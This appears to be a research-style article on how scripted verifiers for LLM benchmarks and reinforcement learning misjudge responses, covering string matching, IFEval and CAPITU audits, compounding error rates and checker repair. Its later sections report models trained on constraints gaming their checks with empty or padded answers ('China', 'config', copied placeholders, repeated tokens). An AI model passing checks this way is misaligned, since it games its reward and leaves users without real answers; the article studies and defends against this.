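| System | Correct by exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
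| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT scored worst under exact matching, though people rated one version of it the best. Without examples showing how short the answers should be, it tended to write full sentences, which rarely equal a listed answer. String matching can therefore rank systems wrongly, not just lower every score by a similar amount. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between exact matching and human ratings was only 0.23.

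Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact matching had rejected:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" |
| a question with many possible answers | 20.6% | a nature reserve missing from the list |
| a different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" |
| an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the list | about 14% | "K'iche" listed as Mexico's largest ethnic group |

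Searching for the listed answer inside the response would have marked some of these correct. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" contains the listed answer, "1995". Such answers made up about a tenth of the 493. No matching method could help when the list was wrong.

Regular expressions did better. On an older set of 444 questions whose answers were written as patterns, matching ranked most systems in the same order as people did, but it underestimated the systems' accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points.

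More recently, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They tested eight models on questions about given passages, and two of the researchers labelled 1,288 answers. The correlation with these labels was 0.22 for exact matching and 0.40 for an F1 score based on shared words, but 0.85 for the best LLM judge. Some of the mismatches were trivial, such as "93.5%" for "93.5". A checker that parses numbers would accept that answer, but it would need another way to tell 93.5% from 93.5 kilometers.

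Exact matching can miss many correct answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) found 669 exact matches, and an LLM judge accepted 2,887 other answers. People checked 135 of the 2,887 and found 129 correct. If that sample is representative, exact matching found only about a fifth of the correct answers.

String matching can still be good enough to compare systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, most string-based scores ranked systems much as people did. The researchers attribute this to the many names in the answers, which have fewer acceptable variants than explanations do.

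### Short answers inside long text

Gao and colleagues extended these methods to longer answers in ALCE, a benchmark for answers that cite their sources. It has three sets of 1,000 questions, and checks each set differently:

| Set | Example question | Check for facts |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | When did the US break away from England? | share of several short answers that appear as strings |
| QAMPARI | Which films have Gong Li in their cast? | precision and recall of a list |
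| ELI5 | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | share of three claims that the response implies |

The question about England is ambiguous, because the US declared independence in July 1776 but signed a peace treaty in September 1783. If the list has both dates, a response with only one of them gets 50%. A response that attaches each date to the wrong event gets 100%, because the script checks only whether the strings appear. ChatGPT scored 40.4% on this set in 2023.

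Answers to ELI5 questions are explanations, so a script has no short strings to search for. Gao and colleagues therefore had InstructGPT extract three claims from each human answer, and used the entailment model to check whether a response implied them. They examined 120 of the claims by hand and found 112 relevant and faithful to the original. The entailment model's judgments matched people's on 80.0% of 120 response-claim pairs.

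An error rate of one pair in five is large compared with ChatGPT's score of 12.0% on this set. Some false passes and false fails would cancel out in the average, but the verdict on any single response is not very reliable. The model dates from 2022, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

### "Must include" checks for web agents

Web agents often finish a task by writing an answer, and a script has to check whether it is right. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, checks results in several ways. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which adopted the same system, defines three of them. "Exact match" requires the output to equal the right answer, "must include" requires the right answer to appear anywhere in the output, and "fuzzy match" uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), WebArena has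 176 "must include" tasks and 45 "exact match" tasks.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an exact string match can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and that an agent can pass a "must include" check by listing everything on the website. In one task, the user wants to know how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. A search for "63" would reject "an hour and three minutes" but accept a list of every number from 1 to 100.

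The team behind the Surfer 2 agent replaced the string checks with a majority vote of five LLM judges, to penalize false passes on "must include" tasks and forgive harmless differences on "exact match" tasks. They also corrected wrong labels in 71 tasks by hand, since changing the grader could not have fixed those.

The software company ServiceNow kept the scripts in its *WebArena Verified* project but changed the form of the answers. It audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and made the agent return a JSON object with separate fields for the outcome and the data. The script can then compare dates with dates and numbers with numbers instead of searching through a paragraph. This reduced false fails by about 11% for the agent ServiceNow tested. According to the project's documentation, modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. A later release, described in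 ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, uses neither substring matching nor LLM judges.

ServiceNow's approach seems better where possible, because the program doesn't have to interpret prose. It suits answers such as a travel time or a list of products, but it wouldn't work for a biography, because the user wants the prose itself.

Audits continue to find false fails. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task version of the original benchmark in four settings. They then reviewed the failed runs, using screenshots and the state of the websites:

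| Setting | Passed by the script | Passed after review | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, with written guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, with written guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

About one in ten recorded failures (47 of 468) were actually successes. Some answers had the right content in the wrong format or with harmless extra text. Others gave a list in a different order, though the task hadn't specified one. In some runs, the agent had changed the website correctly but the script didn't detect the change.

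Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. They don't show how many recorded successes were false passes, the error a "must include" check is most likely to make, so the true scores could be lower than the corrected ones.

### Padding and invented facts

A coverage score counts the required facts that appear in a text and ignores everything else, so adding text can raise the score but never lower it. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, warns that substring matching favors wordy models. Substring matching can also give credit when a model mentions the right answer in its reasoning but gives a different final answer.

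ALCE's results show how large the effect can be. For each question, a search system ranks passages of 100 words from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues measured how many of the required short answers the passages contain, which is also the coverage that a model would get by pasting them:

| Response to the ASQA questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| first two sentences of the top passage | 18.9% |
| top passage | 35.1% |
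| ChatGPT, using five passages | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, using 20 passages | 44.4% |
| top five passages | 56.8% |
| top 100 passages | 78.4% |

Pasting five passages would beat GPT-4, and pasting 100 would do much better, but few people would want to read a 10,000-word answer to a simple question. ALCE partly guards against this with a fluency score, which compares responses with human writing. The top passage scored 20.8, while ChatGPT scored 66.6. A length limit would be simpler and would also stop an agent from listing a whole website.

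A check for invented facts works in the other direction. It starts from the claims in the response and tests whether each is correct, which gives the response's precision. Suppose two biographies have ten required facts, and everything else in them is invented:

| Biography | Required facts included | Invented claims | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
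| B | 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Biography B covers more of the required facts, but three quarters of its claims are false. Biography A has a much higher F1 score when coverage is used as recall.

Precision is easiest to measure for lists, because each item is a separate claim. *ListQA* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score lists of facts this way. Human graders checked 3,313 items from three models, and their F1 scores correlated at 0.965 with the judge's. The graders found that GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.346 and a recall of 0.372, so about two thirds of the items it listed were wrong, which a check for coverage alone would have missed.

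To check prose, a program must first split the text into claims, and there is no single right way to do so. "Ashley Bell, a painter, moved to Leeds in 1985" could count as one claim or three. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) measures how many more claims a response makes than its source text. In its tests, language models usually split a text into two or three more claims than people did. The choice of split can change the precision, since a long false sentence may count as one error or several.

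The checker also needs something to compare the claims with. LongWeave's biographies are fictional, so any specific claim that doesn't follow from the prompt is an invention, but in a biography of a real person, such a claim may be a true fact that the list omits. The *TimeWarp* checker can reject an answer that contains a forbidden string, but this catches only mistakes that someone anticipated.

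Language models can also miss invented details when they judge answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples. Of these, 47 contained claims that the researchers couldn't trace to a source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 when judging them, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

Checking precision doesn't prevent copying. A response that repeated LongWeave's list of triples instead of giving a biography would have perfect coverage and precision, because it would include every required fact and invent nothing. A script could reject any response that contains "Ashley Bell birth year 1961" word for word, but "Ashley Bell has the birth year 1961" would still pass.

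## How often are the verdicts wrong, and why?

Fact checks often fail because people can word the same fact in many ways. Word counts and format checks also give wrong verdicts on ordinary responses, even when the model isn't exploiting the rules. This often happens because the script checks something different from what the prompt requested, and rarely because of an arithmetic error.

### Faulty test cases in IFEval

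Before building IFEval++, Dong and colleagues corrected flaws that they or other users had noticed in IFEval's 541 prompts. They sort the flaws into four classes:

| Flaw | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| the checker can't test what the prompt requires | "#" must appear at least four times, but the character counter accepts only the letters a to z | the script can't give a valid verdict |
| the settings contradict the prompt | the prompt wants the letter "o" at least 6 times, and the settings say less than 6 | the verdict is reversed |
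| a typing error misleads the model | the prompt asks for exactly 6 asterisks and then shows 7 | the model must choose between the number and the example |
| the constraints are incompatible | the model must repeat a request that contains a comma, but use no commas | every response breaks a constraint |

Contradictory settings are especially harmful because a model can fail for following the prompt, while one that ignores it could pass. In one case, the prompt required the letter "o" six times, but the checker accepted only fewer than six. Dong and colleagues rewrote the prompt to ask for fewer than six. For the "#" problem, they changed the code so that the counter accepts any character.

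They list 49 revised prompts, or 9% of the benchmark, but most of the revisions are minor. In 29 cases, the prompt calls for all capitals or all lowercase, and the checker also requires English, which the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers added "in English" to these prompts. Models usually answer an English prompt in English, so this mismatch probably affected few verdicts. Four other prompts call for two responses without specifying that they must differ.

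The remaining 16 are more serious. Six are impossible and five contradict their settings. Three require a single language, including one that calls for a joke only in Swahili but requires the words "thursday" and "amalgamation". One specifies "at least 5 sections", but the script accepts exactly five, and one has the extra asterisk.

Flaws on this scale made little difference in 2023, when GPT-4 failed 125 of the 541 prompts, but they matter more now. GPT-5 failed only about 22 prompts on the corrected version, and the impossible and contradictory cases alone could have added 11 failures for a model that followed the original wording as closely as possible.

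Loose scoring tests each constraint separately, so it can pass a response even when the constraints can't all be met. For example, a prompt might require the model to repeat a request that contains commas, but also to use no commas. If the model repeats the request on its first line and uses no commas after that, the full response passes the repetition check, and the response with its first line removed passes the comma check.

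### An audit of 100 verdicts

To find out how often a script misjudges real responses, someone has to read the responses, not just review the prompts. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues did this in *CAPITU* (2026) for a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese. Its prompts ask for reviews, letters and essays about eight classic works of Brazilian literature, with script-checkable constraints drawn from 59 types.

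The researchers took 100 verdicts on responses from six models, spread over different kinds of constraint and levels of difficulty. A human annotator judged whether each response met the constraint, without seeing the script's verdict:

| | Human: constraint met | Human: constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| Script: pass | 53 | 0 |
| Script: fail | 8 | 39 |

The script and the annotator agreed on 92 of the 100. All eight errors were false fails, and they had three causes.

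Five involved bullet lists. Each prompt asked only for a list, but the program that generated the prompts had also set a random minimum number of items, which the prompt did not include. IFEval has the same kind of mismatch.

Two more errors came from a ban on first-person pronouns. The Portuguese word "nos" can mean "us" or "in the", as in "nos momentos" ("in the moments"), and the script's rule for telling them apart failed. In the last case, the model had to use a certain number of connecting words, such as "therefore", and the script's list didn't include all the ones the model used.

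### One audit, several error rates

The eight errors give quite different percentages, depending on the question:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the audited verdicts was wrong? | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| What share of the script's fails was wrong? | 8 / 47 | 17% |
| What share of the compliant responses did the script reject? | 8 / 61 | 13% |

The 13% applies only to this sample, because the researchers deliberately included many fails. The six models normally met about 92% of the constraints, so 1,000 ordinary verdicts would include about 80 fails. If 17% of those are wrong, the script rejects about 14 of roughly 934 compliant responses, or 1.5%. This fits Bonás and colleagues' estimate that correcting the errors would raise most models' scores by one or two percentage points. The 17% is uncertain, since 8 errors in 47 are compatible with a true rate from about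 9% to 30%.

Finding no false passes among 53 is good evidence, but it doesn't rule them out. If a share p of all passes were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)⁵³. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.5%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 5.5%. The sample also contains fewer passes than there are constraint types, so the annotator checked no passes for some types.

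Bonás and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as their reported scores suggest. That is plausible, but the audit is too small to establish it. Passes are far more common than fails, so even a low rate of false passes would matter. If 2% of passes were false, an audit of 53 passes would find no false passes about a third of the time, but 1,000 ordinary verdicts would include about 18 of them, more than the 14 false fails.

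Whether a verdict is wrong can also depend on how one reads the constraint. One *CAPITU* prompt requires the response to start with the word "Observando" ("observing"). Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a Markdown heading whose first word was "Observando". The script failed the response because its first character was the # that marks a heading. Bonás and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, but a person reading the formatted page would see "Observando" first.

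Another prompt asks for an acrostic of exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU" ("sky"), which is impossible if every line counts, because the word has only three letters. According to the paper's appendix, the script checks the first letter of each sentence instead, so a response could pass by spreading three sentences over eight lines, even though it wouldn't do what the prompt literally asks.

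### Larger audits of short answers

Researchers have studied far larger samples for programs that check short answers, mostly in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR. In one, rule-based checkers for mathematics had a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. But their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. On general science questions, recall was 0.35 to 0.58.

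In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were actually correct. Most of these were wrongly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2".

The error rate depends heavily on how the checker is configured. One audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on correct answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and the strictest only 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewritten answers. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so it would accept 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

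These results apply only partly to free-form text. Mathematics checkers most often err by rejecting a correct answer written in a different form. A word-count check doesn't compare the text with a reference answer, so the recall figures have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to searches for keywords and facts, which can miss paraphrases in the same way.

The high precision is less likely to carry over. A wrong number seldom matches the right one by accident, but a text can easily have the feature a script measures without meeting the constraint. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested which instruction a model follows when the developer and the user disagree, using scripts for 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as past tense and present tense. The tense script mainly counts past-tense verbs and treats their absence as a sign of the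 present, so it accepted the future-tense sentence "You will not be able to cook meals from scratch" as present tense. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity in that experiment, but an ordinary model could also write in the future tense.

Gupta and Joshi similarly find that scripts comparing an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while scripts that test a substitute for the real goal can err by accepting bad ones. Many writing constraints need a substitute, so a developer can't assume that a script for prose will make only the safer error of rejecting good text.

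Configuration matters for scripts that check prose, as it does for mathematics checkers. A mathematics checker has to find the final answer in a longer response, and Gupta and Joshi report that this step alone can change scores on one well-known test by up to 10 points. A script for prose similarly has to decide whether a heading or an opening remark belongs to the response.

### How small errors add up

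An error rate that looks harmless for one check can become serious when a response must pass several. If each of n checks wrongly fails a share e of compliant responses, and the errors are independent, the share of fully compliant responses that fail at least one check is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With five checks that each wrongly fail 5%, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The table compares that error rate with the 1.5% estimated for *CAPITU*:

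| Checks per response | Wrongly failed, if e = 5% | Wrongly failed, if e = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 7% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

Requiring every check to pass makes false passes rarer, even though it makes false fails more common. Suppose each check also wrongly accepts 5% of the responses that break its constraint. A response that breaks one of five constraints passes overall only if the check for that constraint wrongly accepts it and the other four correctly accept it, which happens 4% of the time. If it breaks two, the chance is about 0.2%.

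This lowers scores and also brings them closer together. If a is the share of compliant responses that fail, b is the share of non-compliant ones that pass, and t is the true score, then

measured score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

In the example with five checks, the verifier rejects 23% of good responses (a = 0.23). It accepts 4% of bad ones (b = 0.04) if each breaks just one constraint. A perfect model would score 77%. Two models with true scores of 90% and 80% would score about 70% and 63%, so the 10-point gap between them would shrink to about 7 points.

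Real errors are seldom independent. A heading at the top of a response could cause errors in both a first-word check and an acrostic check. If all five checks erred on the same 5% of responses, only 5% would fail, but if their errors never overlapped, 25% would, so the 23% is close to the worst case.

Running a benchmark several times doesn't remove these errors, because the script repeats its mistake whenever the same situation arises. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model gave eight answers to each question. The checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within each group of eight, although some of that correlation may only reflect how hard the questions were.

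Random errors weaken the training signal by the factor 1 − a − b, the same factor by which they shrank the gap between the two models. Some models can tolerate many such errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones.

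### Repairing a checker

Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed 19 of the 41 verifiers after auditing their scripts. They looked especially at responses that scored close to the pass mark and at those in which the model refused or commented on its instructions. They kept a change only if it improved the verdicts without worsening results on simpler cases or creating serious new errors.

Their finished scripts contain many small rules for handling such responses. Most of these rules could also cause an error of their own:

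| Rule | Error it prevents | Error it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| turn curly apostrophes into straight ones | a search for "I'm" misses the same word with a curly apostrophe | almost none |
| ignore quoted or emphasized mentions of a forbidden word | "I will avoid the word 'however'" fails | a real use of the word in bold passes |
| skip refusals and remarks about the instructions before looking for the required first word | a remark hides the correct opening | a response with an unwanted preamble passes |
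| reject JSON that follows a long preamble with headings | an article with some JSON at the end passes as JSON | a short preamble may still pass |
| accept text that a language detector labels Catalan or Portuguese as Spanish | the detector mislabels Spanish | a response in Portuguese passes |
| allow up to 0.3% capitals in lowercase text | one stray capital fails a long response | a real slip goes unnoticed |

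Two of these rules reasonably treat preambles in opposite ways. If another program has to read the JSON, any text before it could cause a crash, so the response should fail. A person who asked for a letter beginning with "Greetings" can easily delete a remark above it, so that response should pass.

Several of the scripts give a score between 0 and 1, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off for each. They tried 1,000 values per script and looked for one that separated clear cases correctly and fell where few responses scored, so that a tiny difference in the text would rarely change the verdict.

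Sometimes the prompt is easier to fix than the script. The false fails for bullet lists in *CAPITU* would disappear if the prompt stated the minimum number of items. Literal wording also helps. Portuguese speakers add "-inho" to a noun to suggest something small, but a script can't reliably recognize these diminutives, since "vinho" ("wine") has the same ending and isn't one. Bonás and colleagues therefore ask for words "ending in -inho", a constraint that "vinho" meets.

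### Testing a checker on known cases

A developer can test a verifier before using it by altering a correct answer in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then checking whether the verifier responds correctly. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone, tested its verifier this way. The verifier compares each change an agent makes, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. Fixed rules check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and an LLM judge compares the wording of messages.

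The same method works for a writing constraint. Suppose the notice about the desk lamp must not use the word "cheap", though it may mention the word in quotation marks. One script searches for the whole word, and a revised version ignores words in quotation marks or bold:

| Text | Right verdict | Whole-word search | Revised search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `This lamp is inexpensive.` | pass | pass | pass |
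| `This lamp is cheap.` | fail | fail | fail |
| `CHEAP lamps this week.` | fail | fail | fail |
| `As you asked, I have avoided "cheap".` | pass | fail | pass |
| `A **cheap** lamp for students.` | fail | fail | pass |

The revision corrects a false fail but introduces a false pass. A developer who tested it only on the sentence that prompted the change would miss this, so every old case is worth rerunning after each repair.

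*Gaia2* notes that such tests catch only the problems someone has anticipated, and that the altered answers may not resemble what an agent really does. The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, so it rejected about one successful run in 20. *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the same verifier, used these runs to test a language model that judged each run without fixed rules. The model's precision was only 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures.

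Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which AI agents repair old programs or write new ones from a specification. They found 28 defects in their own verifiers. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One of the two defects that let incorrect work pass was a rule that required only 90% of cases to succeed, so 12 of 13 circuit designs were enough for full marks, even if the thirteenth was provably wrong.

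Liu and colleagues recommend solving every task exactly as instructed, then checking whether the result passes. When they did this, they found that four of their numerical tolerances were too strict for the prescribed methods. For a writing benchmark, this would mean producing at least one passing response to every prompt, which is impossible for six of IFEval's prompts.

They also suggest looking for cases where several models give the same "wrong" answer. Three models once produced identical currency figures that differed from the official ones, and the official calculation turned out to include a factor missing from the instructions. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, though, since models can share a mistake.

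In *CAPITU*, three of OpenAI's models met at least 99% of all the constraints but only 80% to 90% of those about punctuation, mainly because the script found no quoted text where the prompt required it. The models may be at fault, as Bonás and colleagues say, but it is odd for such strong models to fail such an easy constraint. Reading the failed responses would show whether the script had missed any quoted text.

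Another recommendation is to work out some expected answers by hand. If a developer tests the verifier with the same program that produced the official answers, the test will pass even when those answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues found such an error only after three models produced identical logs that differed from the official one. The official log contradicted an example in the task's instructions.

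To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a script's passes are false, someone must read about 300 passes and find no errors. It makes sense to sample passes and fails separately, as Bonás and colleagues did, and then adjust for how common each is in ordinary use.

An audit can also go out of date because the model's writing changes during training. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own responses at both the start and the end of training. A first-word check that works well on plain paragraphs could reject good responses if the model starts putting a heading above everything it writes.

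## Can a response pass every check and still be a bad answer?

A bug-free verifier can still pass a useless response, because it checks only whether the response meets the constraint, not whether it answers the request. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, a request with the constraint that the response include exactly five numbers. The model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three LLM judges gave this answer an average of 2.00 out of 10. Without the constraint, the model wrote a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33.

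The response contains exactly five numbers, so this isn't a false pass. An audit comparing the script's verdicts with a person's would find nothing wrong. A full explanation could also have included exactly five numbers, so the constraint wasn't much of an obstacle to a good answer.

### The pattern across frontier models

Yoon and colleagues tested a range of current frontier models on IFBench, the benchmark of 58 unusual constraints. They measured constraint satisfaction as the percentage of prompts whose responses passed under loose scoring. To measure response quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rate how well the response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings.

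Models that met more constraints tended to give worse responses. These models might simply have been worse at answering questions, so the researchers also gave the models the same requests without constraints, and all the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and they fell most for the models that met the most constraints.

People use constraint scores to choose between models. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, and several developers do the same in their technical reports. A buyer who relied on those scores could pick the model that gives the emptiest answers.

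The pattern doesn't prove that the best-scoring models take shortcuts, though. A model that tries to follow a difficult constraint may have to write something awkward, while one that ignores it can write a normal answer that scores low on constraint satisfaction and high on quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even an excellent writer would produce a worse summary under that rule. Training experiments provide better evidence because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

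### How the reward favors empty answers

Most of these experiments use a form of RLVR called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which makes a response more likely only if its reward is above the average for that prompt.

Suppose the request is for an essay in which no word may appear more than four times. This is hard in a long text, since "the" alone will usually break the limit, but a one-word response can't fail. If the model writes four full essays, one of which passes, and four one-word responses, five of the eight responses pass and the average reward is 0.625. Each pass is 0.375 above the average and each fail is 0.625 below it:

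| Responses | Passed | Total difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| four full essays | 1 | 0.375 − (3 × 0.625) = −1.5 |
| four one-word responses | 4 | 4 × 0.375 = +1.5 |

The one successful essay gets as much credit as each one-word response, but the three failed essays make the model less likely to write essays. Training therefore pushes the model towards very short responses. The verifier's reward does not counter this, although developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

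*LIFT* reports on a model that had to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model's entire response was "China", and it got the full reward.

### From Tulu 3 to OLMo 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports, under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", that reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting model usually lowered the trained model's average score across all tests. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. The developers released a checkpoint from before the end of training, which scored 82.4%.

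This fairly light training did little harm to the model's ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.5 to 34.5.

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues used a method they call IF-RLVR (IF stands for instruction following) to train a model from the same family much more heavily on constraints. Its IFEval and IFBench scores rose sharply, but its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the benchmark prompt with the constraints removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, it gave higher ratings to the model from before the training.

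One example is a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The constraints call for at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model's output repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions a price.

To reduce this problem, the researchers added a reward model trained on human preferences. It affects the reward only if the response meets at least some of the constraints:

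```
V = the verifier's reward, S = the reward model's score

V + 1      if V is above 0 and S is above 7
V - 0.5    if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
V          if V is 0
```

If the verifier's reward is 1, a good answer gets 2 and a poor one gets 0.5. These are the results:

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
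| trained with the verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| trained with the verifier and the reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but the IFBench score rose by only 4.5 points instead of 19.1. *Tulu 3* had advised against adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward because it made the results noisier. But that experiment used mathematics problems, where a correct answer is already what the user wanted. A verifier for a writing constraint doesn't assess the answer itself, so a second signal is more useful there.

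The problem also seems to affect released models. The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR. The earlier versions had been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Yoon and colleagues compared the before and after versions of three models on IFBench. In all three cases, the RLVR version satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses.

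The comparison can't show that the constraints caused the decline. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the training also covered other subjects, such as mathematics and code, each with its own verifier. Any of these could have changed how the models answer ordinary requests.

Developers still train models this way. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 training steps on OLMo 3's constraint prompts. It recommends fixed rules over a learned reward model because this "avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces". A persuasive style might raise a reward model's score, but it can't change the result of a word count. However, 400 words of nonsense can still pass a check that only counts words.

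### Training on constraints alone

Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR themselves to isolate the effect of the constraints. They used five model settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model already trained with DPO. The training data contained 95,373 requests with one to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses.

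Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Untrained models had the most trouble with constraints on individual words, such as a limit on repetition. Trained models improved the most on these constraints, but the quality of their responses also fell the furthest, and the responses became much shorter. This fits the essay example, since an empty answer has the greatest advantage when a full answer would probably fail.

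Two of the trained models' responses passed every check but each got a quality rating of 1. One prompt was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, and the whole response was "config". Another was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model listed the four names after the right symbols but defined none of them.

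*LIFT* found the same tendency after training a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the constraints in IFTrain. The median response to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By the end, 38% of the responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. Some prompts may have deserved a short answer, but probably not that many.

### Four shortcuts and a set of traps

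Very short answers are only one way to pass without answering. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, describe four others, which they saw while training models on constraints:

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| copied placeholders | the model writes `<<title>>` instead of making up a title |
| dummy lists | a list item starts with "bullet 2" and has almost no content |
| repetition | the model writes "p p p" to reach a required count |
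| copied section markers | "Section 1" begins by announcing that it starts with "Section 1" |

In one case, a model was given a passage about sports clubs and asked which British Basketball League team plays in Plymouth. Its answer also had to include at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as [author]. The model wrote, "[author] is very proud to have [team] play at [place]". This response has three placeholders, enough to pass the check, but it doesn't name the team, the Plymouth Raiders, which was in the passage.

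The researchers built trap prompts, which they call trip wires, to measure how often this happens. Each trap has a constraint that makes one of the shortcuts easy to take, and a script that checks the response for patterns showing that the model took it. For example, the prompt may ask for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and the script checks whether the model copied the word "title" between the brackets. The exploit rate is the percentage of traps in which the response matches at least one pattern.

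The trap results never affect the reward. If they did, the model could learn to avoid the listed patterns and find a shortcut that isn't on the list. Guo and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

The traps detect placeholders, lists, repetition and section markers, so they would probably miss the responses "China" and "config", which contain none of these. The exploit rate is therefore better for comparing training methods than for estimating how many answers are empty.

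To discourage the shortcuts during training, Guo and colleagues added an intent check, in which a language model identifies what the user wanted and checks whether the response fully provides it. The response gets a reward only if it passes this check and all the others, which include scripts for constraints such as length and an LLM judge for constraints such as tone.

The intent check reduced the exploit rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not solve the problem. Intent checks by a 7-billion-parameter model still reduced the exploit rate considerably, and checks by a 32-billion-parameter model reduced it slightly more.

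If the researchers had looked only at IFEval scores, they would have wrongly favored training without the intent check, which reached 90.0% but had a high exploit rate. With the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%, and its average over 12 tests of general ability stayed about the same.

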